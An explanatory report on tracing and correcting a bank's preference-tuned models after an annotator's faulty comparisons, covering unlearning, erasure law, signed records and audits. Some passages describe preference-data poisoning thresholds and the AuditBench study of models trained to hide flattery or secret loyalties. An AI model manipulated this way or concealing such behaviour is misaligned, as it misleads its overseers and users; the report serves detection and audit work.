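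Deliberate corruption can do more damage with less data. *SAFER* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which corrupting 0.3% to 0.5% of comparisons was enough to manipulate a model. At the bank, that would be 60 to 100 comparisons. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models and found a log-linear relationship between the corrupted share and its effect, so there is no obvious share below which a dataset is safe. Larger models weren't always more resistant.

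Other results are more reassuring. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), models trained on data with 10% corrupt comparisons only partially carried the unwanted preference over to new prompts. But they still improved on an ordinary benchmark, so a good average score wouldn't have revealed the problem. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which it may take many added corrupt comparisons to mislead the training.

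These studies concern people trying to change a model, but P-17 was only trying to finish sooner. The bank can't determine from them what its 400 comparisons did, so it has to measure the effect itself.

The bank could train five reward models on all 20,000 comparisons and five on the 19,600 that remain without P-17's, using different seeds. If each model takes about two processor-hours, training all ten costs £50. Each model then picks the best of the four saved replies to each complaint from Run 7. In this invented test, two models trained on the full data disagree on 9% of complaints because their seeds differ. A model trained with P-17's comparisons and one trained without them also disagree on 9% overall, but on 15% of complaints about stolen cards. The bank would miss this difference if it looked only at the overall rate, and would blame P-17 for the full 15% if it didn't compare seeds.

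This test works for careless mistakes. If P-17 had corrupted the data deliberately, the effect might appear only on rare prompts that the bank never thought to test, so it would be safer to assume that every descendant was affected.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Cost to the bank | What it fixes | What remains uncertain or unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel the 400 comparisons | £600 | The dataset | Existing models don't change |
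| Retrain the reward model | £5, plus testing | The reward model | The tuned and smaller models don't change |
| Retrain everything | About £2,700, including relabelling | All three models | The new models may differ in other ways |
| Machine unlearning | Little computing, but days of an engineer's time | Possibly some of the influence | How much influence remains, and what else got worse |
| Output controls | A few hours' work | Replies that the filter recognises | Everything else |
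| Withdrawal | No computing; staff lose the better drafts | Stops further harm at once | The fallback model's own faults |

Relabelling the 400 comparisons would cost £600, assuming three minutes per comparison at £30 an hour. Retraining everything would add £5 for the reward model, £480 for the tuned model, an assumed £100 for the smaller model and £1,500 for reviewers to test both language models. The bank could save the £600 by dropping the comparisons, but it would then lose 40% of its data on stolen cards.

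The bank has to correct the reward model first, then use it to tune a fresh copy of the downloaded model, and then generate new replies for the smaller model to imitate. If it continued training the current tuned model instead, the result would keep whatever that model had learned from P-17's comparisons.

At these prices, full retraining is the obvious choice. For a developer whose training run costs millions, unlearning is much more tempting.

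### Whether unlearning works

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the model. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) describes a two-stage method for unlearning preference comparisons. The method first reverses the reward model's training updates for the selected comparisons, then adjusts the language model using the altered reward model. The paper also warns that a comparison with a bad influence on one prompt may help with others, so removing it completely can make the responses to those prompts worse.

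Unlearning often hides information without removing it. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six methods on three models. Emphasising certain keywords in the prompt brought back much of the "forgotten" knowledge, and methods that penalised the model more aggressively damaged its general abilities. The review *SoK* (2025) concludes that a common family of methods suppresses information instead of erasing it, and that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can bring it back. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies that recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge.

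Unlearning has a more basic problem when a model was trained in stages, as the bank's was. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that the result then depends on the order of the stages. A method that uses only the data to be forgotten therefore can't reliably produce the model that the bank would have got by retraining without that data.

Most of these tests measure whether a model can still recall facts. A preference for flattering or long-winded replies isn't a fact, and it might be easier or harder to remove. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) finds that tests on a model alone can't show that the unlearned data's influence has gone from outside data stores or won't return in later updates. It calls for evaluations that track these dependencies, which requires lineage. At the bank, unlearning P-17's comparisons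 in the tuned model would not change the smaller one.

Exact removal is possible if the developer prepares for it. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, recorded the order of the examples, the seeds and the learning rates, then replayed the training with the unwanted examples replaced by blanks that contributed nothing. For a one-billion-parameter model, a replay omitting 400 of 4,000 examples matched, bit for bit, a separate run without them. The log kept the deleted examples' identifiers but not their text, which is useful for any erasure request.

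However, the replay has to start before the first unwanted example. If P-17's 400 comparisons were scattered randomly through the 20,000, the first would come at around the 50th comparison. RM-3's training used 64 comparisons per step and went through the data twice, so the first unwanted comparison would fall in the first of its 625 steps. Replay would therefore take as much computation as retraining. Replaying the tuned model's training would also require generating new answers, because a different reward model gives different rewards.

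### The bank's decision

The bank's record of the case might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Contractor's notice about P-17, 14 September 2026 |
| Comparisons | 400, listed by identifier; blocked from new snapshots the same day |
| Models affected | RM-3, Run 7's model and its reruns, the smaller model |
| Estimated effect | None visible overall; clear for stolen cards |
| Immediate step | The untuned model drafts replies about stolen cards from 15 September |
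| Remedy | Relabel the 400, then retrain all three models in order |
| Rejected | Unlearning, because no available test could confirm that it had worked |
| Replies already sent | Reviewers to check 200 about stolen cards |
| Approved by | Head of complaints, after the validator's review |

Retraining changes future drafts but doesn't correct the replies already sent, which are easy to forget. A customer who received a wrong answer in July still has it. The bank could take the immediate step only because it had kept a fallback, as OpenAI had when it rolled back GPT-4o.

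If the 400 comparisons had been unlicensed, their estimated effect would have mattered much less, because the bank would have needed either permission to use them or models trained without them, even if they had improved its replies.

### Erasure and unlawful training in Europe

Under the GDPR, people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data in certain circumstances, including when it processed the data unlawfully. If the customer with the late fee asks for this, the bank has to check more than the comparison, because the complaint may also appear in Run 7's prompts, the saved replies, annotators' rationales, backups, and copies held by the contractor or the model judge's supplier. Legal duties may require the bank to keep its complaints file, but they seldom justify keeping a second copy for training.

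A European report on the right to erasure, summarised in Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026), lists retention duties, backups and outside processors among the main problems organisations face. The French regulator inspected six organisations in 2025 and found that they generally honoured erasure requests but often had inadequate internal procedures, according to Gibson Dunn's *Europe* (2026).

Deleting training data doesn't change a model already trained on it. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's data-protection regulators, set out what a regulator can do when a developer has trained a model on personal data unlawfully. The regulator can fine the developer, temporarily restrict processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. Where partial erasure isn't possible, it may order the developer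 to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. The order has to be proportionate, and the regulator may consider whether retraining would solve the problem. A bank that can find and remove the affected records therefore has a much better argument for keeping the rest.

The opinion distinguishes three situations:

- The organisation that trained the model also uses it, and the model still contains personal data. Regulators decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too.
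- Another organisation uses such a model. It should have made an appropriate check, for example on whether the data came from a breach or a court had found an infringement. The bank is in this position with its downloaded base model.
- The developer has made the model anonymous. The unlawful training shouldn't then affect its later use, but the developer has to demonstrate the anonymity and can't just assert it.

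The EDPB lists output filters and techniques for suppressing personal data as supporting measures. It also suggests leaving time between collecting data and training on it, so that people can exercise their rights first. The bank could wait 30 days before training on a complaint. This has almost no drawback, and some requests that would have come too late would arrive before training.

Enforcement against generative AI has been limited. On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled Italy's €15 million fine on OpenAI, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which describes the fine as the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe over the period when generative AI launched. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry in 2025 into X's use of personal data to train generative AI, according to its *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026).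 Authorities have gone further on facial recognition. France and Greece ordered Clearview AI to delete biometric data, according to Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement*.

EU law may also change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced a negotiating position that EU governments agreed on 21 October 2026. Under this position, a company that found sensitive data, such as health details, in its training data would have to delete it or, if that wasn't technically possible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. That would give output controls a clearer legal role, but only for sensitive data collected incidentally. The proposal isn't law yet, and KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027.

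### Model-deletion orders in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has ordered companies to delete models as well as data. Its 2019 Cambridge Analytica order covered algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from data collected illegally from Facebook users, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). In 2021 the FTC gave the photo app company Everalbum 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms developed even partly with illegally collected data. CyberScoop reported later cases involving a children's diet app and Amazon's Ring cameras.

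Wording like this applies even if the data made up only 2% of the total or had no measurable effect. It could plausibly also cover a smaller model trained on the first model's replies. The FTC generally has no authority over banks, so an order would be more likely to affect the bank through one of its suppliers.

The FTC now seems less willing to use this remedy. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote a commissioner who called such deletions "the more extreme measures" but said that all options remained open. That day the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement required no deletion. In December 2025 the FTC had set aside an order against Rytr, which sells AI writing tools. That order didn't concern model deletion, but Inside Privacy notes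 that setting it aside was the first action under a government instruction to review all the agency's orders for burdens on AI.

The FTC was still ordering deletion in June 2026, when it required an education technology company to delete unnecessary data after a breach (Mealey's, *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach*, 2026). Reuters reported that Clarifai also deleted 3 million OkCupid photos and the models trained on them (*AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*, 2026). The company didn't respond when asked how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use. It had received the photos 12 years earlier, so lineage records may need to be kept after the staff who trained the models have left.

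### Correcting a model without lineage

If the bank had kept only its training files, it would know that about 400 comparisons were bad but not which ones. The contractor might be able to identify them from its own records. Otherwise the bank would have to relabel all 14,000 human comparisons, which would cost £21,000 instead of £600, or discard them and keep only the 6,000 from the model judge.

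An organisation that doesn't know which models used a dataset should start with every model trained after the data arrived. It can then rule models out using whatever evidence survives, such as storage logs, computing invoices, file checksums and engineers' messages. If a supplier trained a model, the organisation should ask for a written answer and record the model's status as unknown if the supplier refuses.

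Tests can't show that a model is unaffected, because a model trained on faulty or withdrawn data can still behave well. The organisation has to treat any model it can't rule out as affected, then retrain it on data of known origin or withdraw it. If the organisation has only 90 days to comply, as Everalbum did, it might have to delete models that were never trained on the data.

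## Protecting the records against alteration

The bank could trace annotator P-17's comparisons only because nobody had tampered with its records. But anyone who can edit the database could delete an embarrassing failed run, and a faulty script could overwrite verdicts unnoticed. An auditor who receives the snapshot in 2028 needs a way to check that it is the one the bank used to train RM-3 in 2026.

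### From one comparison to a signed snapshot

The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a checksum designed so that nobody can find a second input with the same result. SHA-256, a common one, turns a record of any length into 32 bytes. The bank writes each comparison in a fixed layout before hashing it, because even reordering the fields would change the hash. If somebody later changes the winner of the late-fee comparison from A to B, the record no longer matches its hash.

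The bank then combines the 20,000 hashes into a Merkle tree. Software joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 10,000 hashes, then 5,000, and so on until one is left. This last hash is called the root, and it changes if any comparison is changed. Reaching it takes 15 rounds, because 20,000 is between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768).

A single hash of the whole file would also reveal a change, but the auditor would need the whole file to check it. With a tree, the bank can prove that one comparison belongs to the snapshot by giving the auditor that record and the 15 hashes, one from each level of the tree, needed to recompute the root. The hashes take up 15 × 32 = 480 bytes, and the other 19,999 comparisons stay private. Doubling the dataset would add one more hash to the proof.

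The bank also has to show when it made the root. It can sign the root with a private key, but it controls its own clock, so it could change a verdict in 2028, build a new tree and backdate the signature to June 2026. Before training starts, it should therefore give the signed root to an outsider, such as its auditor, or enter it in a public log that allows only additions. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, keeps such a log. According to PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, people checking a model can confirm that its signature is in the log, and signers can watch the log for signatures they didn't make.

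The annotation contractor should sign each weekly batch before delivering it. If a verdict turns out to have changed, the bank can tell whether it changed before or after delivery. The bank should record corrections in a new snapshot with its own root. When it relabels P-17's 400 comparisons, it should also keep the old root, because that is the one that matches RM-3.

### Linking the training steps

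A signed root identifies the snapshot but doesn't connect it to a model. For that, the bank needs an attestation for each step, which is a signed statement that the step used certain inputs and produced certain outputs. A widely used framework for these is in-toto, which came from software security. As *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains, an in-toto statement has one or more subjects (the things it is about), a predicate type (the kind of claim) and a predicate (the claim itself). The bank's chain could look like this:

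| Step | Inputs, each with its hash | Outputs, each with its hash | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble the snapshot | Contractor's signed batches, judge's 6,000 verdicts, both guideline versions | Root of the snapshot | Data server |
| Train RM-3 | Snapshot, base model, code, settings | RM-3's weights | Training server |
| Run 7 | RM-3, base model, 12,000 prompts, program that checks replies, code, settings | Tuned model, 48,000 saved answers | Training server |
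| Approve the release | Tuned model, test results | Approval record | Head of complaints |

To check the deployed model, the auditor hashes its weights and finds the attestation that lists this hash as an output. The auditor then traces each input in the same way, back to the contractor's batches. If somebody swapped the snapshot between two steps, the output hash of one step wouldn't match the input hash of the next.

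Ordinary training logs are weaker evidence than authenticated records. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) note that experiment trackers typically provide metadata without authentication, so a reader can't tell who wrote it or whether it has changed. Their system requires an attestation for every change to a model, and they tried a prototype while fine-tuning two existing text models.

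An attestation is only as reliable as the server that signs it. A compromised server could hash the approved snapshot, train on a different one, and sign a statement that looks valid. The bank can make this harder by denying the tuning team access to the signing key.

### Hashes and the right to erasure

A hash can reveal information even though it doesn't contain the complaint. The bank has only 35 annotators, so anyone who knew their pseudonyms could hash all 35 and see which one matched. Someone who had the text of a complaint could hash it to find out whether the bank had trained on it.

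The remedy is a salt, a long random number that the bank adds to the data before hashing and stores separately from the tree. The bank should salt and hash the complaint, the two answers, the written rationale and the annotator's pseudonym separately. It then builds the comparison's hash from these hashes and the less sensitive fields, such as the verdict and guideline version. If the customer with the late fee asks for erasure, the bank deletes the texts and their salts but keeps the hashes. The root stays valid, and an auditor can still confirm that comparison 7,312 was a verdict for A under version 2.

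The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) describe the same arrangement for blockchains, which are shared databases that are very hard to alter. The measures suit any record meant to be permanent, including the bank's tree, although the tree isn't a blockchain and parts of the guidelines don't cover chains that one organisation runs for itself.

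Salting doesn't remove the conflict completely:

- The EDPB treats a salted hash as personal data. Once the salt is gone, the hash "should not be linkable" to the original, provided that the salt never leaked and nobody has broken the algorithm. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* criticises the final text for not explaining when hashing amounts to anonymisation, so the bank can't be sure that the leftover hash is outside the GDPR.
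- Erasure works only if the bank deletes every copy of the salt along with the text.
- After erasure, nobody can read the complaint to judge whether the verdict was reasonable, and the bank can't retrain RM-3 on exactly the original data.

Only the root should go into a public log, since nobody can remove an entry later. The EDPB also advises planning for algorithms to fail, possibly because of quantum computers. A bank that keeps its records for ten years should be ready to hash and sign them again with a newer algorithm while the old one is still secure.

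### What the existing formats can express

The bank doesn't have to invent its own file formats, but the common ones weren't designed for preference data.

A bill of materials lists the components of a product. SPDX and CycloneDX are the two main formats for software, and *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes how both now extend to models, datasets and configurations. If the base model had a flaw, the bank could use these lists to find every product that contains the model. However, *Agentic process evidence* notes that they record what a product contains, but not how it was made. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) finds that current standards don't capture the full complexity of AI systems, including the lineage of datasets.

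*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) describes SLSA, another framework from software security, as grading how trustworthy the record of a build is. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, provides a tool that signs models of any format or size. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the signature covers a list of the model's files and their hashes, and this list can also include information about the dataset. The bank could put the snapshot's root in the list, so that anyone who has the weights can find the matching data.

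| Format | What it can express about preference data | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV | The whole graph: comparisons, annotators, guidelines as plans, and the models derived from them | Any protection against changes, unless the bank signs the graph separately |
| SPDX and CycloneDX | The snapshot, base model and judge as components of the tuned model | How each verdict came about |
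| SLSA | A training run's output, builder, settings and inputs | The annotation that came before the run |
| in-toto | Any step, including annotation, if the bank defines a suitable predicate type | A ready-made vocabulary that outsiders would understand |
| OpenSSF model signing | The signed weights, with a note of the snapshot's root | How the bank made the weights |

The bank would do best to describe its comparisons in PROV's terms, use in-toto for the training steps, and sign the finished weights with OpenSSF's tool. A bill of materials is most useful when a model passes between companies. For a downloaded model, the bank could mark each attribute as declared, inferred or unresolved, as the tool kBs-aibom does when it writes CycloneDX bills of materials. The bank would usually mark the developer's preference data as unresolved.

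### Proving that training happened as stated

Cheating is a bigger worry when another company owns the server. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) notes that a tuning service could skip some of the customer's data or use different settings, and the customer would see only the result. Researchers have proposed three main ways to detect or prevent this.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the "proof of training data". The developer gives a checker the data, code and checkpoints, and the checker tests whether they are consistent with each other.

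A dishonest developer might invent a dataset after training that appears to have produced the finished weights. To prevent this, the developer has to calculate the random seed from the hashes of all the data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing a single bit of one example gives a completely different order, which wouldn't match the checkpoints.

The checker can test the order of the training data because models briefly memorise what they have just seen. At the first checkpoint after the model trains on an example, its loss on that example is unusually low compared with its loss on examples kept out of training, and the gap then shrinks. Invented checkpoints lack this pattern. The checker can also rerun suspicious stretches of training and compare the results with the recorded checkpoints, allowing some difference because reruns never match exactly.

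These tests revealed even small omissions of data. Secret additions are harder to catch, because the checker can't test for examples it doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to one stretch of training, the weights changed suspiciously, but they say their tests would miss a modest addition to a few stretches. The 60 to 100 corrupted comparisons that might be enough to manipulate the bank's model could therefore go unnoticed. The method also can't cover Run 7, because it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance. The bank could still adopt the seed rule for RM-3 at no cost, by calculating the seed from the snapshot's root instead of choosing 41.

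Some processors, known as trusted hardware, can isolate a program from the rest of the computer, even from the computer's owner, and sign a measurement of the software they loaded. If the program hashes the snapshot, trains on it and signs the hash of the new weights, the operator can't swap the data between hashing and training. This works for any training method, including the one used in Run 7.

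According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), most widely available hardware protects only the main processor, where training a large model is often impractical. Newer graphics processors have their own protection. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid found that this protection reduced training performance by 10% to 13% on eight graphics processors, because they have to encrypt what they send each other. At that rate, Run 7 would cost about £50 to £60 more. Asad and Grunseid's company, Confidential.ai, has a commercial interest in the technology, and they measured its speed but did not test whether the protection works. The checker also has to trust the chip maker. Spoczynski and colleagues, who rely on such hardware, do not consider physical attacks on it.

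A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince a checker that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data or weights. The checker needs only seconds and doesn't have to trust a chip maker. Producing the proof takes much more computation, because the developer has to redo the original computation in exact whole-number arithmetic and account for every intermediate value.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved the training of adapters in *zkLoRA*, using one example per step. Xia and colleagues estimated that proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. For a 13-billion-parameter model and a 2,048-token input, proving one step took them 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte processor has. If the same ratio held for the bank, proving RM-3's training would cost about £5,000, compared with £5 for the training itself, and proving Run 7 would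 cost about £480,000.

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, report much faster steps but do not give the model's size, so their figures are hard to compare. Their Merkle tree stores the source and licence of every example, and the proof can show that training used only permitted examples. This would suit a bank that uses borrowed preference comparisons, but they only sketch how to extend the system to preference training such as DPO.

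*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the computation by proving a finished model's test scores instead. The developer commits to the model, an auditor then picks the test questions, and the developer proves how the model scores on them. A supplier could use this to prove test results to the bank without handing over the model's weights, but the proof would not show which comparisons the supplier trained on.

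| Method | Size of models tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training history (Choi and colleagues) | 70 million to 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of the training computation, plus any retraining |
| Trusted hardware (Asad and Grunseid) | About 41 and 43 billion | 10% to 13% |
| Proof of adapter training (Liao and colleagues) | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds per step, plus 156 to 554 seconds to commit to the values |
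| Proof of adapter training (Akgül and colleagues) | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| Proof of a test score (Liang and colleagues) | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41 to 131 seconds for 512 tokens, counting only the main operations |

Hashes and attestations are probably enough for a model that the bank trains itself, and they cost almost nothing. Trusted hardware is worth paying for if an outside company does the training. Zero-knowledge proofs of tuning are still too slow, and too far from the bank's training methods, to require in a contract.

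### A signed false label

P-17's 400 comparisons would pass all of these checks. Their hashes match, they belong under the root, and a zero-knowledge proof could show that RM-3 learned from them exactly as the bank stated. The 2,000 faulty scores in UltraFeedback would have passed too. None of these checks tests whether a label is correct, and a signature may make people trust a false label more.

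*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* similarly warns against automatically treating attestations and bills of materials as proof that a system is safe or that a person with authority approved it. A signature does establish who is responsible. The contractor can't later deny having delivered P-17's verdicts, and the bank can't change them unnoticed. To check whether the verdicts are right, someone has to judge a sample of the pairs again.

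## Auditing the records and the model

Suppose the bank hires an outside auditor to check whether its signed records are true. The audit is in August 2026, two months after the bank approved the model from Run 7 and a month before the contractor's notice about annotator P-17. Unlike internal audit, this auditor tests the records and the model directly.

### Agreeing on scope and access

The bank and the auditor first need questions that are specific enough for evidence to answer, which "Is the model well governed?" is not. They can ask whether the annotators and the judge made the 20,000 comparisons in the way the records describe, whether RM-3 learned from those comparisons, and whether the tuned model now behaves as the guidelines intend.

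An audit should cover every model trained directly or indirectly on the comparisons. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit can correctly clear a company's best-known system and miss a riskier one elsewhere. At the bank, an audit of Run 7's model alone would miss the smaller model trained on its replies.

The auditor also needs evidence from outside the tuning team, or the audit will only compare the team's records with each other. Useful sources include the annotation platform's logs, the contractor's invoices, the bills for computing and for the judge, and interviews with a few annotators.

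### Looking for missing records

To find missing records, the auditor starts from outside evidence and looks for the records that should match it, because sampling the existing records can't reveal what is missing. Suppose the contractor billed the bank for 14,350 comparisons, but the snapshot has only 14,000 human comparisons. The other 350 may have failed a quality check, or somebody may have removed verdicts they disliked. The bank should be able to produce all 350, with the reason for leaving each one out.

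Computing bills can reveal a training run that is missing from the records. A run like Run 7 takes 192 processor-hours. If the tuning team used 500 processor-hours in early June, and the records of Runs 6 and 7 explain only 290, the remaining 210 are enough for an unrecorded run. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting. They consider it technically difficult at large AI companies, where auditors may have to take the figures on trust. It is much easier with the bank's eight processors. The auditor should also ask what happened to Runs 1 to 5, because the record of Run 7 mentions only Run 6.

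### Sampling the records

The auditor draws 400 comparisons at random and checks each record's accuracy against outside evidence. The snapshot's signed root lets the auditor confirm that nobody altered those records after the draw.

Suppose 12 of the 400 records give the wrong version of the guidelines (or, for the judge's comparisons, of its prompt). One record might say version 2, for example, when the platform's log shows that the annotator's screen displayed version 1. The error rate in the sample is 3%, but another sample would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives a plausible range for the whole dataset:

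(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of errors in the sample (0.03), n is the sample size (400), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.7% to 5.2%, or roughly 340 to 1,030 of the 20,000 comparisons. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 1.3% to 4.7%, but it is unreliable when errors are rare.

The dates of the 12 errors matter as much as their number. If ten of them come from the week when the bank introduced version 2, the bank should check every comparison from that week. If the 12 errors are spread over several months, a lasting fault in the software is more likely.

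If an audit finds no errors in a sample of 300 records, the dataset could still have an error rate of about 1%, or 200 comparisons. At that rate, a sample of 300 would contain no errors about one time in 20, as with the 300 drafts in the monitoring example.

Sampling is even weaker against deliberate corruption. Earlier studies suggest that 60 corrupted comparisons might be enough to manipulate a model trained on 20,000. A random sample of 400 would miss all 60 about 30% of the time. Even if the sample included a corrupted comparison, the auditor could pass it, because an attacker can fill in every field correctly.

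### Relabelling comparisons blind

Accurate records can still contain poor verdicts, so the auditor has new people judge some of the pairs again. They shouldn't work for the same contractor as the original judges or see the original verdicts, scores or rationales. The auditor also randomizes which answer appears on the left.

The new annotators have to use the version of the guidelines that applied when the data was first labeled. In *Helpful or Safe?*, the scorer that judged only safety disagreed with most of UltraFeedback's verdicts. An auditor who changed the criteria could similarly find "errors" in a carefully labeled dataset. One of the study's general-purpose scorers had never been trained on UltraFeedback. This is a sensible precaution because a model trained on a dataset may repeat its mistakes.

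Suppose the auditor arranges for 20 comparisons from each of the 35 annotators to be judged again. At three minutes each and £30 an hour, these 700 judgments cost £1,050. The new verdicts match the old ones on 70% of pairs. This is in line with the bank's own second opinions on 1,000 pairs, which matched the first verdicts 72% of the time, because a gap of up to about four percentage points could easily be chance.

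Relabelling could have exposed P-17 a month early, depending on how well the chatbot that P-17 used judged the comparisons. If it chose almost at random, the new verdicts would match about 10 of P-17's 20, compared with 14 for a typical annotator. But a typical annotator would also score 10 or lower about 5% of the time, so one or two of the other 34 would probably look just as suspicious. The auditor should therefore relabel another 100 comparisons from anyone with a low score, which would usually show whether the score was due to chance. If the chatbot judged as well as a person, relabelling wouldn't reveal the copying.

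The auditor should also have people repeat 300 of the judge's 6,000 comparisons, for another £450, because the bank's reviewers may never have compared the judge's verdicts with human ones.

### Working out what the dataset rewards

Relabelling measures how consistent the verdicts are, but it doesn't show what the winning answers have in common. Two research tools look for those shared features.

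The first starts from a list of 40 traits, such as being more concise, polite or confident. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, have a language model read each pair and pick the answer that shows a trait more, or report that the trait doesn't apply. The software then compares these choices with the human verdicts:

strength = 2 × (agreement − 0.5) × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs to which the trait applies, and agreement is the share of those pairs in which people preferred the answer that shows it more. If one answer apologises more than the other in 60% of the bank's pairs, and people preferred that answer in 65% of those pairs, the strength is 2 × (0.65 − 0.5) × 0.6 = 0.18. Strength runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when people tended to reject the trait.

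In 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on models' answers, voters most rewarded structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16), followed by factual correctness (0.11). In MultiPref, verbosity had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 for expert annotators, 0.37 for crowdworkers and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. A bank that replaces expert annotators with a model judge may therefore reward longer replies more strongly.

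To estimate the tool's error rate, two of the researchers labelled ten traits by hand on 101 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in most experiments, matched the combined human labels 80% of the time on whether a trait applied. Where both labelled a trait as relevant, their answers matched 88% of the time on average. For factual correctness this fell to 64%, against 50% expected by chance, although the two researchers agreed with each other 90% of the time. The figure of 0.11 for factual correctness therefore deserves little confidence. Findeis and colleagues also checked whether an annotating model favours its own family. The average effect was tiny (about 0.02), but it reached 0.54 for one trait.

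A list of traits can only find what somebody thought to put on it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, let the traits emerge from the data:

1. They turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each difference with about four of 32 possible features.
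3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. Another model tests the description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop descriptions that don't fit.
4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning against an answer of the same length.

The first three steps don't use the verdicts, so a bank could run them before paying annotators. If the two answers in each of its pairs always explained a fee the same way, annotating them could not teach the model which explanation was better.

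Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. In the Arena data, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, and users often chose an unsafe answer over a correct refusal. The researchers reversed the preference labels on 1,000 such pairs and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and its other results barely changed. Random guessing would score 25% on the safety questions.

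Another finding shows why an auditor should read the pairs behind a number. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to what users had asked. The annotators didn't seem hostile to the environment, since three quarters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. But a reward model trained on these pairs could learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

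The features scored 0.672 at predicting verdicts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An ordinary reward model scored 0.766, so the features miss part of what a reward model learns. Some annotators had also written down their reasons, and 60.4% of those reasons matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

Both tools find correlations, so neither can prove why an annotator chose an answer. They are also poor at identifying factual errors. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The bank's auditor would still need someone who knows the card terms to check whether annotators rewarded false explanations of late fees.

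The bank's most useful test would be to analyse the data collected under each guideline version separately. If conciseness had a strength of 0.20 under version 1 and −0.10 under version 2, RM-3 would have learned from contradictory instructions. Movva and colleagues found similar conflicts between public datasets. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and in Arena but less likely in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data.

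### Retraining the reward model and testing behaviour

The auditor can retrain RM-3 from the snapshot with several seeds, as in the test of P-17's comparisons. If the retrained copies disagree with each other on 9% of complaints but disagree with RM-3 on 20%, the bank probably trained RM-3 on different data or with different settings from those in its records. If the auditor also reruns the tuned model, its score should fall within the range of the bank's own reruns.

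After checking the deployed model's hash, the auditor writes new test complaints, which the bank doesn't see in advance. Some should test for behaviour that the dataset rewards. For example, if annotators favoured apologies, the auditor can write complaints in which the customer is plainly wrong and count how often the model admits fault.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests how likely an auditor is to find a problem that nobody has mentioned. The researchers trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit to it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses at its behaviour, succeeding if at least one was correct.

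| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a second model that wrote varied texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |

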